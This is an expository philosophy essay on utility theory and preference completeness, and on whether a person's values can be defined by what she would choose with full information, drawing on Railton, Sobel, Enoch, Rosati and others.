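# Defining an agent's values by its fully informed choices, and whether preference orderings are complete

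## How does a utility function rank everything an agent could do?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each thing an agent could choose, with higher numbers for the things the agent prefers. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, and philosophers use them to describe what an agent values. Another proposal defines an agent's values, without using numbers, as whatever it would choose if it knew everything. A utility function and a fully informed choice contain different amounts of information. How much they differ depends on what a utility function contains and on what an agent's preferences must be like for one to exist.

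### Options and preferences

An option is something an agent could choose, and a menu is the set of options available on one occasion. Suppose Ines has just left school and her menu consists of four offers: a place to study medicine, a place to study law, a place at a music conservatory, and a job in a warehouse.

The theory starts from comparisons between pairs of options. For any two options x and y, Ines either holds x to be at least as good as y or does not, and her preference relation is the record of all these comparisons. She strictly prefers x to y if she holds x to be at least as good as y but does not hold y to be at least as good as x. She is indifferent if she holds each to be at least as good as the other. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) presents these definitions through an imaginary questionnaire that covers every pair of options and allows three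 answers: I prefer x to y, I prefer y to x, or I regard them as equally desirable. A person's preferences are the answers she would give, even if she has never thought about the questions.

The questionnaire doesn't include "none of these" as an answer, but the definitions allow it. Ines might hold neither that law is at least as good as music nor that music is at least as good as law, in which case she has a preferential gap between them. A gap looks much like indifference, since in both cases she prefers neither option, but a small improvement to one option can distinguish them. Suppose the law school adds £100 to its scholarship. If Ines was indifferent between law and music, she now prefers law. If she had a gap, she can prefer law with the extra £100 to law without it and still not prefer the improved offer to music.

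A preference ordering is complete if, for any two options, the agent considers at least one to be at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever the agent considers x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, it also considers x at least as good as z.

An example in Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, shows how the two conditions interact. Someone thinks $1,000 is about the right sum to allocate to a project, and likes an allocation less the further it moves from $1,000 in either direction. She prefers $955 to $950, yet has no sure preference between $950 and $1,080, or between $955 and $1,080. If she were indifferent in both of those comparisons, transitivity would make her indifferent between $950 and $955 as well, and she is not. So if her preferences are transitive, at least one of the comparisons with $1,080 is a gap. (Fishburn himself uses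 "indifference" for any absence of strict preference. His word therefore covers the person who sees no difference, the person who is unsure and the person who finds the options incomparable. On the narrower definition above, only the person who holds the options to be equally good is indifferent.)

People do not reliably meet either condition. Osborne and Rubinstein posted an online questionnaire with 36 questions about nine holiday packages, and by April 2018 only 15% of roughly 1,300 responses contained no violations of transitivity. The median response violated transitivity in six of the 84 possible sets of three packages. Some violations arose because the same weekend in Paris appeared twice, with its features listed in a different order. However, these results are weak evidence against transitivity as a standard. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* compares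 such violations to mistakes in arithmetic, which do not show that the rules of arithmetic are wrong.

Completeness is more doubtful even as a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two more people in the world learning to read versus two more people living to sixty. It is not obvious that a reasonable agent must be able to compare these. Whether preferences are complete depends largely on what a preference is. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, they are automatically complete, because an agent who faces a choice always does something. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent can lack such a judgement.

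### From a ranking to numbers

Set the gap aside for now and give Ines a complete ranking. She prefers medicine to everything else, she is indifferent between law and music, and she prefers each of those to the warehouse:

medicine ≻ law ∼ music ≻ warehouse

Here ≻ means strict preference and ∼ means indifference. A utility function u represents this ranking if, for every pair of options x and y, u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when Ines considers x at least as good as y.

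A simple way to find a utility function is to score each option by the number of options on the menu that it is at least as good as, counting itself. Medicine gets 4 and the warehouse gets 1. Law and music each get 3, because each is at least as good as itself, the other and the warehouse.

The recipe works for any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options. Take any two options x and y. If Ines considers x at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's number is no lower than y's. If she does not, then by completeness she considers y at least as good as x, and by transitivity y's count includes everything in x's count. It also includes y itself, which x's count leaves out, so y's number is strictly higher. The numbers therefore fall in the same order as the options.

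Conversely, any ranking that has a utility function must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is. Suppose Ines has a gap between law and music. The recipe still produces numbers, but law drops to 2 (itself and the warehouse) and so does music, and equal numbers would mean she is indifferent between them, which she is not. If law with the extra £100 is added as a fifth option, the recipe gives it 3 against music's 2, although she does not prefer it to music. No other recipe would help, because of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Representing a ranking with gaps takes something other than a single utility function, such as a set of them.

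Osborne and Rubinstein prove the same result differently. They remove the worst options from the menu, then the worst of what remains, and so on, and number each option by the stage at which they remove it. In Ines's case, the warehouse gets 1, law and music get 2, and medicine gets 3. Elsewhere they use arbitrary numbers to illustrate a ranking of the same shape.

| Option | Number of options it is at least as good as | Stage at which it goes | Osborne and Rubinstein's illustration |
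|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Law | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Music | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Warehouse | 1 | 1 | −17 |

All three columns are utility functions for the same ranking. Any change that keeps larger numbers larger and equal numbers equal gives another, because the definition of representation depends only on which of two numbers is larger. Utility of this kind is called ordinal because it represents only the order of the options. The gaps between the numbers don't show which options are closer together. In the first column, medicine is one point above law, and law is two points above the warehouse, but cubing the numbers gives 64, 27, 27 and 1, which puts law closer to the warehouse than to medicine.

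*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* compares ranking options to writing them on lined paper. The agent puts better options on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. Completeness guarantees that every option has a line, and transitivity guarantees that no option needs more than one. She then numbers the lines, using any numbers that increase up the page. An option's utility is the number of its line, so it isn't an amount of pleasure or part of the reason Ines prefers medicine.

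### A complete ranking with no utility function

With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity may not be enough to guarantee that a utility function can represent the ranking. The standard counterexample is a lexicographic ranking, which compares options on one feature and uses another only to break ties.

A utility function can represent any lexicographic ranking of finitely many options. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema with 2,000 seats and a customer who wants above all to sit far back and, within a row, to sit far to the left. Her seats can be numbered 1 to 2,000 by counting how many seats each one is at least as good as. A utility function also exists for infinitely many options if they can be written in a list. Counting no longer works, because an option may be at least as good as infinitely many others, but Fishburn's method goes down the list and numbers each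 option in turn: a new high if it beats everything so far, a new low if it loses to everything so far, the same number as any earlier option that is equally good, and otherwise a fraction between the numbers of its nearest neighbours so far, since there is always a fraction between two different numbers.

The economist Gerard Debreu found a kind of ranking that no utility function can represent. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, the options are bundles of two goods, and no amount of good 2 can make up for any loss of good 1. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives an example with the same structure, in which Helen ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only when two cars are equally efficient. Both features vary continuously, and her ranking is complete and transitive.

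Suppose nevertheless that Helen had a utility function. At each level of efficiency, she prefers a fast car to a slow one, so the fast car has a higher number, and we can choose a fraction between the two numbers. She prefers even the slow car at a higher level of efficiency to the fast car at a lower level, so the interval between the higher level's numbers lies entirely above the lower level's interval and the two fractions are different. Every level of efficiency would therefore have its own fraction. But mathematicians can put all the fractions into a single list, and Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every point on a continuous scale. There are therefore fewer fractions than levels of efficiency, so Helen has no utility function.

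Fishburn states that a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if some listable collection of positions in the ranking is dense in it, meaning that between any two positions outside the collection there is one that belongs to it. Helen's ranking has no such collection, so it has no utility function, even though it is complete and nothing is wrong with her preferences as preferences. A complete ranking therefore doesn't guarantee a utility function. When an agent has finitely many options, however, a transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if it is complete.

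### From outcomes to actions

So far, the utility function has assigned numbers to options. For an agent with full information, an option is an action together with its known outcome, so ranking outcomes also ranks actions. If Ines knows exactly what would follow from accepting each offer, she can give each acceptance the utility of the life it leads to. Her ranking of actions is then complete and transitive because her ranking of outcomes is. Since her beliefs match the facts, the ranking doesn't need to account for them separately.

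An outcome has to include everything that matters to the agent, or the ranking will seem to change with circumstances. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of coffee and beer. Hardly anyone prefers one to the other regardless of the situation, but many people prefer coffee with breakfast and beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn.

Without full information, an action is a lottery that may lead to any of several outcomes, each with some probability. Suppose Ines learns that half of all medical students at her university fail and that, if she failed, she would end up in the warehouse, while law is safe. An obvious way to compare the two is by expected utility, which multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. On the counting numbers, medicine comes to (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, which is less than law's 3. But ordinal numbers can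 change freely as long as their order does not. If medicine gets 10 instead of 4, the expected utility of the gamble is 5.5, which is more than 3. Both sets of numbers represent the same ranking of outcomes, but law has the higher expected utility under the first and medicine under the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranking lotteries consistently requires cardinal utility, which also represents the relative sizes of the differences between options.

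John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what an agent's preferences must be like for such numbers to exist. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, with a certain outcome as the special case of a lottery with one prize. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent holds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if one lottery is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, then the one at the start is at least as good as the third.
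- Continuity: if an option falls between a better one and a worse one, some lottery between the better and the worse is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: if the agent mixes each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, the ranking of the two does not change.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent's ranking of lotteries matches their order by expected utility. The agent's preferences over lotteries determine these utilities except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

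Continuity is more reasonable than it first looks. It implies that people would accept some small chance of death for $10, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would take such a chance by crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Independence has well-known counterexamples in how people choose between gambles. The theorem itself is beyond dispute, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a version of the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Like many textbooks, the paper combines completeness and transitivity into a single axiom of "order", so a list of three axioms may still include completeness.

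Completeness is a much stronger requirement when it covers lotteries. Osborne and Rubinstein picture the lotteries over three outcomes as the points of a triangle, and the agent must be able to compare every point with every other. Ines has four outcomes, which form only six pairs. With lotteries, she must also be able to compare law with a 50% chance of medicine and otherwise the warehouse, with a 51% chance, and with every other chance. If she has a gap between law and music, no theorem about lotteries removes it, because law for certain and music for certain are themselves lotteries.

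### What a choice picks out

A ranking determines what an agent will choose from any menu, apart from ties, because the agent takes an option that no other option on the menu outranks. If the medical school withdraws its offer, Ines will choose law or music, which she ranks equally. A preference relation can also cover outcomes that no one can choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* mentions a man who would prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico.

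The inference from choice back to ranking is much weaker. Economists who describe people as maximising utility mean only that people rank no available option above the one they take. When Ines, knowing everything, picks medicine from her four offers, her choice shows that she does not rank law, music or the warehouse above it. Her utility function also ranks law and music equally, and both above the warehouse, but she could have made the same choice if she ranked those three in the opposite order or had no ranking of them.

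## Why define values by what an agent would choose if it knew everything?

In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic mixes tonic with petrol that he believes is gin. If he drinks it, he will have chosen to drink petrol, but nobody would conclude that he values drinking petrol. He chose it because he wanted gin and had a false belief about what was in the glass. Someone who saw only the choice couldn't tell whether he wanted petrol or mistook it for gin.

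The obvious correction is to ask what he would choose if he knew what was in the glass. That one fact is enough in his case, but other choices go wrong because people lack other facts. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Similarly, someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it even though they would love it. Almost any fact could matter to some choice, so the general correction defines an agent's values as what the agent would choose with full information, meaning knowledge of every fact that could bear on the choice.

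Another reason philosophers have liked this idea is that it keeps a person's values connected to the person. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, finds it hard to believe that we could benefit someone by giving her things she will never take any interest in. A fully informed choice is still her choice, so it can correct her without replacing her tastes with someone else's. The idea also needs no facts about value beyond facts about psychology, which Lewis (1999) presents as a feature of his own version in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989.

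### Five versions

Henry Sidgwick discussed the idea at length in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907). He considered defining a person's good as what he would desire if he thought he could get it by his own action and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The more strongly he would desire something, the more desirable it would be. An emotional forecast requires more than knowing the facts. Ines, the school-leaver with offers from medicine, law, music and a warehouse, might know that junior doctors work nights but not grasp how it would feel to do so for years. Heathwood notes that Sidgwick did not ultimately adopt this definition.

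In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt defined rational desires as those that would survive a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the agent repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the appropriate times. An aversion to dogs that began with a single bite might not survive it. The agent need not be omniscient, because the facts are limited to those available in the agent's own day through science, public evidence and logic. The procedure excludes value judgements, because otherwise it would assume what it is meant to explain. On Brandt's proposal, to call something good is to say that a person would desire it after this procedure.

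The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on mistakes, from true preferences. A person's true preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the frame of mind that most favours rational choice. The last condition matters because someone in a rage may know all the relevant facts and still prefer something he will regret an hour later.

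Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the idealised self unlimited powers of thought and imagination. It knows the laws of nature and everything about its own constitution, capacities, circumstances and history, and it makes no mistakes in choosing means to its ends. A person's non-moral good is what this idealised self would want the actual self to want. Railton uses this condition, rather than simply what the idealised self would want, to meet an objection to the simpler versions.

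Lewis proposes that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains how he understood the terms of this definition. To value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes desires smoking but doesn't value it. Conditions are ideal when we have imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which is less than knowing every truth about the world. "We" may be a large group of people with similar dispositions or, in the extreme case, only the speaker.

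| Version | Response of the idealised self | What the response defines |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Desiring, more or less strongly | A person's good |
| Brandt | Desiring | What is good |
| Harsanyi | Preferring | What is good for a person |
| Railton | Wanting the actual self to want | A person's non-moral good |
| Lewis | Valuing, or desiring to desire | Values |

(Williams's own subject was a person's reasons for action, and he required only that the agent have no false beliefs.)

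None of the five uses choosing, so the proposal that an agent's values are whatever it would choose simplifies all of them. Wanting differs from choosing because wants have strengths and extend to options the agent doesn't take, though economists who take preferences to be nothing more than dispositions to choose would see little difference. Railton says that the idealised self's views generate a ranking of what would be better or worse for the actual self, and Sidgwick's strengths of desire would also give the relative sizes of the differences. A single choice from one menu gives neither the ranking nor the sizes.

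The third column matters too, because a person's good is narrower than her values. Sobel (1997), in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, imagines preferring, for moral reasons, that ten thousand acres of rainforest survive rather than that he get an important promotion. Even if that preference is fully informed, the promotion may still be better for him. Theorists of a person's good therefore count only some informed desires. Sidgwick counted what a man desires for himself, Brandt counted self-interested desires and Railton counts non-moral ones, but Sobel thinks nobody has found a convincing way to separate the desires that count from those that don't. A definition of an agent's values can avoid this problem, since saving the rainforest may well be one of those values.

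### Why the idealised self can't simply choose for itself

In the simplest version of this view, something is valuable to an agent if the agent's idealised self would choose it for itself. Suppose a music conservatory offers Ines a trial week for £20. She doesn't know whether she would enjoy studying music all day, and £20 is a small price for finding out. Her idealised self already knows how the week would go and what she would learn from it, so it would keep the money. The simplest version therefore implies that the week is worth less than £20 to Ines, but it is worth more than that to her because she lacks full information. The same problem arises if she values learning for its own sake, because her idealised self has nothing left to learn.

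Another problem is that full knowledge changes a person's tastes and abilities along with her beliefs. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, accepts that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but says that giving him caviar now, before he has acquired the taste, would be no favour. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the case of an uneducated labourer whose idealised self has learned mathematics and longs to work on a hard problem. That longing has little to do with what would be good for the labourer. The mistake, which philosophers call the conditional fallacy, is to define something by what would be true under a certain condition when meeting that condition would change the thing itself.

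Railton avoids it by asking what the idealised self would want its actual self to want, or to seek, if it were in the actual self's condition and circumstances, rather than what it wants for itself. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. His idealised self knows this, as well as how little he would enjoy clear fluids and what would happen if he stayed dehydrated. Taking all of this into account, it would want him to want clear fluids. Railton's question also gives the right answer about the trial week, because Ines's idealised self, imagining itself back in her position with her ignorance, would want her to go.

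On the simplest version, the idealised self chooses for itself, while on Railton's it advises the actual self. But Heathwood points out that the idealised self might find the actual self's ignorance and poor taste pathetic, and wish it ill. Griffin's idealised self might think, "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me."

The idealised self can give terrible advice even if it has no contempt for the actual person. A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), describes a man whose strongest desire is never to become less intelligent than he has been, and who would rather die than decline. Full information and good reasoning about means need not remove this desire, so his idealised self may share it. But being in the actual man's condition would be a catastrophic decline for the idealised self, so it would want to die if it were in his position, even though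 he has not declined at all. The post credits Liz Harman with two possible solutions. One is to fix what the desire refers to before idealising, so that it remains a desire not to become less intelligent than the actual man is. The other is to ask the idealised self what it wants on the assumption that it is, and always has been, in his condition.

Either solution would probably work for this man, but neither would help someone whose idealised self has a settled contempt for ignorant people, since that attitude doesn't depend on a comparison with its own past self. A theorist could require the idealised self to be benevolent. Heathwood and Shemmer both object that this is circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to define what that is. If the aim is to define an agent's values, the idealised self has to be faithful rather than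 kind, but requiring it to be faithful to the agent's values would also be circular.

Shemmer tries a weaker requirement, that the idealised self must be able to justify its advice, if not to the actual self then to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. Under this requirement, if the idealised self had undergone a religious conversion that its information permitted but did not require, it couldn't simply recommend the same conversion to the actual self. But Shemmer concludes that the advice that meets this requirement no longer matches our ordinary idea of what is good for a person.

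### Do informed choices reveal values or create them?

The discussion so far is compatible with two views of how an agent's fully informed choices relate to its values. On the first, the choices reveal values the agent has independently of them, so they are excellent evidence of what those values are. On the second, the choices constitute the agent's values, so an option is valuable to the agent because the agent would choose it with full information, and there is no further fact for the choice to match.

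Heathwood's history of welfare economics contains both readings. In 1920, A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He measured it by what people would pay for things, because that reflects their desires, and their desires are evidence of those states. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and held that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. One of them, Harsanyi, held that the ultimate test of what is good for an individual can only be that individual's own wants and preferences.

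The two readings give different answers when full information has strange effects. In the comments on the 2007 post, its author imagines people built so that learning all the facts about snails would give them a basic desire to count blades of grass. If informed choice constitutes values, counting grass really would be good for these people. But if informed choice only reveals values, the method has failed in this case, and the new desire is no evidence that counting grass is worthwhile. The post's author thinks the desire has no authority, because the facts about snails cause it without giving any reason for it. Another commenter suggests a reply, without endorsing it: a defender of full information could accept the result and add that we have little reason to think our own psychology is like that.

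Many philosophers in this tradition accept the constituting reading. Sobel defines a subjective account of a person's good as one on which the right sort of desires make things good for her, rather than merely tracking what is good. Railton's position is less simple. He says clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts the idealised self would use in reaching its view, such as Lonnie's dehydration, his tastes and the drinks available. The idealised self's want is a consequence of those facts. Railton compares it to an ideally informed physicist's judgement that a uranium sample has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The physical facts explain the judgement, not the other way round. On this account the informed want does reveal what is good for a person, but what is good for them depends largely on how they are made, and not on a standard of value that would hold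 whatever people were like.

### Enoch's watch

David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that anyone who accepts the constituting reading has trouble explaining why full information should matter. His central example, which Sobel quotes, is about a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch's battery is charged and perhaps to have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a better watch is more likely to get it right. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, then, Enoch writes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and there would be no point in charging the battery to make the watch more accurate.

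If an agent's choices are evidence of values that exist independently of them, it makes obvious sense to give the agent full information, because that makes its choices more reliable evidence. But if the choices make the values what they are, Enoch argues, the agent's actual choices should do this just as well as its informed ones, and the theorist needs some other reason to prefer the informed ones.

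Enoch considers several reasons for idealising. One is that it gives more plausible verdicts, which he grants for the sake of argument. But many different theories could be made to fit the same verdicts, so he thinks a theory needs something more in its favour. Another reason, which he takes from Lewis, is that people already trust their desires more when they know what they are choosing. Enoch replies that they do so because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that knowledge helps them detect values that are already there. He concedes that a theorist can escape the challenge to justify idealising by saying that our ordinary idea of value is confused and offering informed desire as a replacement. Sobel observes that this concession covers a lot, because Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in roughly that spirit.

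Sobel's main reply is that the idealisation does have an independent fact to get right, which is what an option would be like, not how valuable it is. He compares a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavour comes first. These precautions make sense because they give her an accurate impression of each flavour. The testers don't need to know which flavour should win, and nothing makes a flavour her favourite except that she likes it best. Sobel thinks full information does the same for larger choices. A desire that depends on a false picture of an option, as in the extreme case of the man with the glass of petrol, is in a sense a desire for the option as the agent imagines it, not as it is.

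Sobel doubts that philosophers adopted full information to get the answers they already wanted. It is notoriously hard to know what a fully informed person would want, so full information would be a poor way to get those answers. He is also unpersuaded by Enoch's claim that a theory which ties a person's good to her own attitudes must start from her actual desires. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and the desires they form after hearing the answer do not seem alien to them.

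This seems to me to be where the reply is at its best, but it supports less than some of the five versions require.

The need for an accurate impression of the options is a reason to require Sidgwick's forecast and Lewis's imaginative acquaintance, but not obviously a reason to require the unlimited intellect that Railton gives the idealised self, or knowledge of facts that make no difference to what any option would be like. Sobel accepts that the justification is only as good as the forecast, and it is a further question whether anyone could perfectly forecast every life open to her. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* and maintained his challenge.

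There is also a simpler way to describe the ice cream test. From the beginning, the taster wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and she only learned from the test which one it was. Such information helps her find the means to an end she already has, and it needn't change what she wants for its own sake. Sobel discusses a view of this sort, which Donald Hubin put forward in 1996, on which only what a person actually desires for its own sake counts. If she is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, that is a sign that she never desired it for its own sake.

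### Doing without the idealised self

Heathwood argues that a theory of a person's good can use actual desires without idealising them. In his example, someone badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that she has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual response is that she wouldn't want the pie if she knew. Heathwood instead separates what is good for her in itself from what is good for her once all the effects are counted. Getting the pie is good for her in itself because she wants it, but it is bad for her overall because it will make her ill and frustrate many of her other desires, such as to avoid feeling sick and to go on a hike. The theory therefore gives the right verdict without considering what she would want if she knew more.

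This answer has the advantage of not depending on a guess about psychology. Even if a person who knew all about her allergy still craved the pie, the verdict would be the same. The answer also avoids the caviar problem and the hostile adviser, since it has no idealised self whose tastes or attitudes could differ from hers. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, cites Lin as another philosopher who, like Heathwood, argues that an account of welfare needs no idealisation.

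The pineapple case is harder for a theory of actual desires, because the person who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it. A defender could say that she will want the taste once she is eating it, and that eating pineapple satisfies this later desire, which will be just as actual. The defender then has to count desires that depend on what the person chooses, and weigh them against her present desires.

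Full information is still useful on Heathwood's view. If the woman with the allergy knew every effect of eating the pie and of leaving it, she would be in a much better position to choose the option that satisfies more of her desires. Her informed choice would be good but not infallible evidence of what is best for her, since she might know everything and eat the pie anyway.

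## Is there one answer to what a fully informed agent would choose?

If an agent's fully informed choices are only evidence of its values, occasional unclear evidence is a minor problem. But if those choices make its values what they are, the agent has definite values only where there is something definite it would choose. Shemmer holds that any theory like Railton's needs these choices to be definite. Such a theory defines a person's good as whatever a procedure produces, rather than listing the things that are good for her, so if the procedure produces nothing definite, the theory hasn't explained what her good is.

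There may be no single answer. Perhaps nobody could have full information about every option, in which case there is no fully informed choice. Or perhaps an agent could become fully informed in many ways, and its choice would depend on how it did so.

### Living every life

Ines has to compare being a doctor, a lawyer, a musician and a warehouse worker. She could learn a lot from descriptions, but Sidgwick's perfect forecast would also include how each life would feel from the inside, which a description doesn't seem to convey. It seems her idealised self would have to live each life to know what it is like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the approach is unworkable, and his argument depends on how anyone could get this knowledge.

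Suppose the idealised Ines lives the four lives in series and remembers the earlier ones. She spends forty years as a doctor, and then she is eighteen again and starts at the conservatory. She will find out what the conservatory is like for someone who remembers a career in medicine, not what it would be like for the actual Ines, who would arrive with no career behind her. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. A person has many possible first kisses, but once she has experienced several of them, she can't experience the next as if she had never kissed anyone. Changing the order of the lives doesn't help, because only the first is unaffected by memories of the others.

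Suppose instead that she forgets all the earlier lives whenever she starts a new one. She experiences each life as Ines would, but she has nothing to compare it with, and she judges it at the end as the person it has made her. The musician may rate her life highly because she has come to care most about music, and the doctor may do the same because she has come to care most about medicine. The theorist then has four verdicts from four rather different people and needs a rule for combining them. Averaging the verdicts requires a common scale, and in a vote each person might choose her own life. The theorist cannot defend a rule by saying that it gets the right answer, because on this view the right answer is whatever the procedure produces.

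The natural fix is to give her back all the memories at the end, so that one person can compare the four lives. The theorist still has to say who that person is, which Sobel called the problem of too many voices. She could have the character of Ines at five, eighteen or fifty, and her view of the lives may depend on which. If experience makes people better judges, an older Ines seems the best choice. But each way her life might go would produce a different older Ines, and these are the people who disagreed in the first place.

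Still, the repair has some merit, since people compare chocolate and strawberry ice cream well enough from memory, even though nobody can taste both at once. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argued that lives are different. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, explains that eating one flavour rather than another doesn't change a person's tastes, whereas choosing a life can mean choosing which tastes to have. Rosati's example is a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An idealised self that could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

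Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a being is very hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible. Shemmer accepts that the argument he finds in Sobel and Rosati defeats Railton's view as it stands, because nobody can occupy conflicting points of view at once. That seems too quick, since we can compare two things from memory without experiencing both together. But even if the being is possible, it must have some personality when it compares the lives, and Rosati's example suggests that this will affect which one it prefers. A sympathetic judge and an obtuse one could both remember the two lives perfectly and still prefer different ones.

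Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), was more concerned with how so much learning would affect the learner. Learning enough could take many lifetimes, and going through the same lives repeatedly could make the idealised self bored, bitter or indifferent. Its choice might then depend on how many times it had gone through each life, which has nothing to do with how good the lives are. Forgetting prevents boredom during a life, because each repetition is like the first, but it may not prevent boredom afterwards, when the idealised self has all its memories back and compares the lives. A theorist could stipulate that the idealised self never gets bored, but susceptibility to boredom is part of what makes Ines want the things she wants, so the stipulation is another decision about what sort of person the judge should be.

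### Experiences that change the judge

Some experiences make these problems especially hard to avoid. Philosophers call an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about. Having a child may be both. An ordinary person deciding whether to have a child can't simply apply the standard models for decisions under ignorance, because those models assume she knows how much she would value each outcome and is unsure only which will occur.

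A fully informed Ines would know what each outcome is like. But she may be able to learn what parenthood is like only by going through it, and going through it may make her care about her child more than her career. If so, informing her also changes the person whose choice was supposed to count. The idealised Ines either is missing information because she lacks the experience, or has it and has a parent's priorities.

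If Ines tries to settle the matter by asking which life she would prefer, she again faces the problem of deciding which of her preferences should break the tie, as *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* points out. The paper adds that letting preferences determine what is better for a person while desires determine what is good for her risks incoherence. For example, Ines might want her life as a musician while living it and be averse to her life as a lawyer, but the preference that breaks the tie might favour law. Law would then be better for her than music, even though music would be good for her and law bad.

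Defenders of full information can reply that the idealised self only needs to know about the experiences, not have them. People know that breaking a leg would be bad without having broken one. Lewis's version, for example, requires only imaginative acquaintance. If the idealised Ines can imagine parenthood accurately without becoming a parent, she can keep her own priorities. This reply is convincing when an experience matters because of features she already cares about, such as pain, tiredness or companionship, but less so when it matters because it gives people something new to care about. She may start to want what a parent wants if she imagines a parent's love vividly enough to appreciate it, but she may give that love too little weight if she only knows that parents feel it.

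Norlin suggests limiting full information to everything the person herself is capable of knowing, and he thinks Rosati might accept an account of that kind. This would avoid superhuman judges, but it would not make the choice more definite. A person with a limited memory can't learn everything about every life, so someone has to decide what she learns, and a different selection may lead to a different choice. Brandt limits the information to the facts available in the agent's own day. Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the state of science in her lifetime.

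### Many ways of knowing everything

Velleman (1988) argues in *Brandt's Definition of Good* that the question of what a person would want if he knew everything is underspecified. Similarly, we can't say what language Ines would speak at home if she had grown up abroad until we know where. No actual person can know everything, so his psychology would have to change a great deal before he could. Many different changes would make this possible, and what he would want may depend on which of them he undergoes. A theorist can remove the uncertainty by specifying one of them, but needs a reason for picking that one.

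The order in which a person learns things might affect what she would choose when fully informed, even if she ends up knowing the same facts. People's values often depend on what they encounter first. Someone who makes friends with a group of musicians at eighteen may find a legal career dull when she hears about it at twenty, while someone who spends those years among lawyers may find music self-indulgent. These effects might disappear once a person knows everything, but they need not, because knowing that she met the musicians first doesn't automatically undo their influence on her values.

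Some ways of becoming fully informed also seem more like damage than learning. Full information presumably includes knowing exactly how heroin feels, and anyone who knew this might want heroin more than anything else. Blows to the head and brainwashing also change what people want, and nobody counts them as ways of idealising a person. But a theorist who takes informed choice to constitute values can't call the craving for heroin a mistake, and needs another reason to exclude it. The same problem arises with the people who would count grass if they knew all about snails.

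If her values were written down somewhere in her head, a theorist could increase her knowledge, check that the writing had not changed, and reject any procedure that altered it. But then it would be simpler to read the writing and skip the idealising. The proposal is useful because people have no such record. Their desires, habits and principles are mixed together and often conflict, and the idealised choice is supposed to turn them into something definite.

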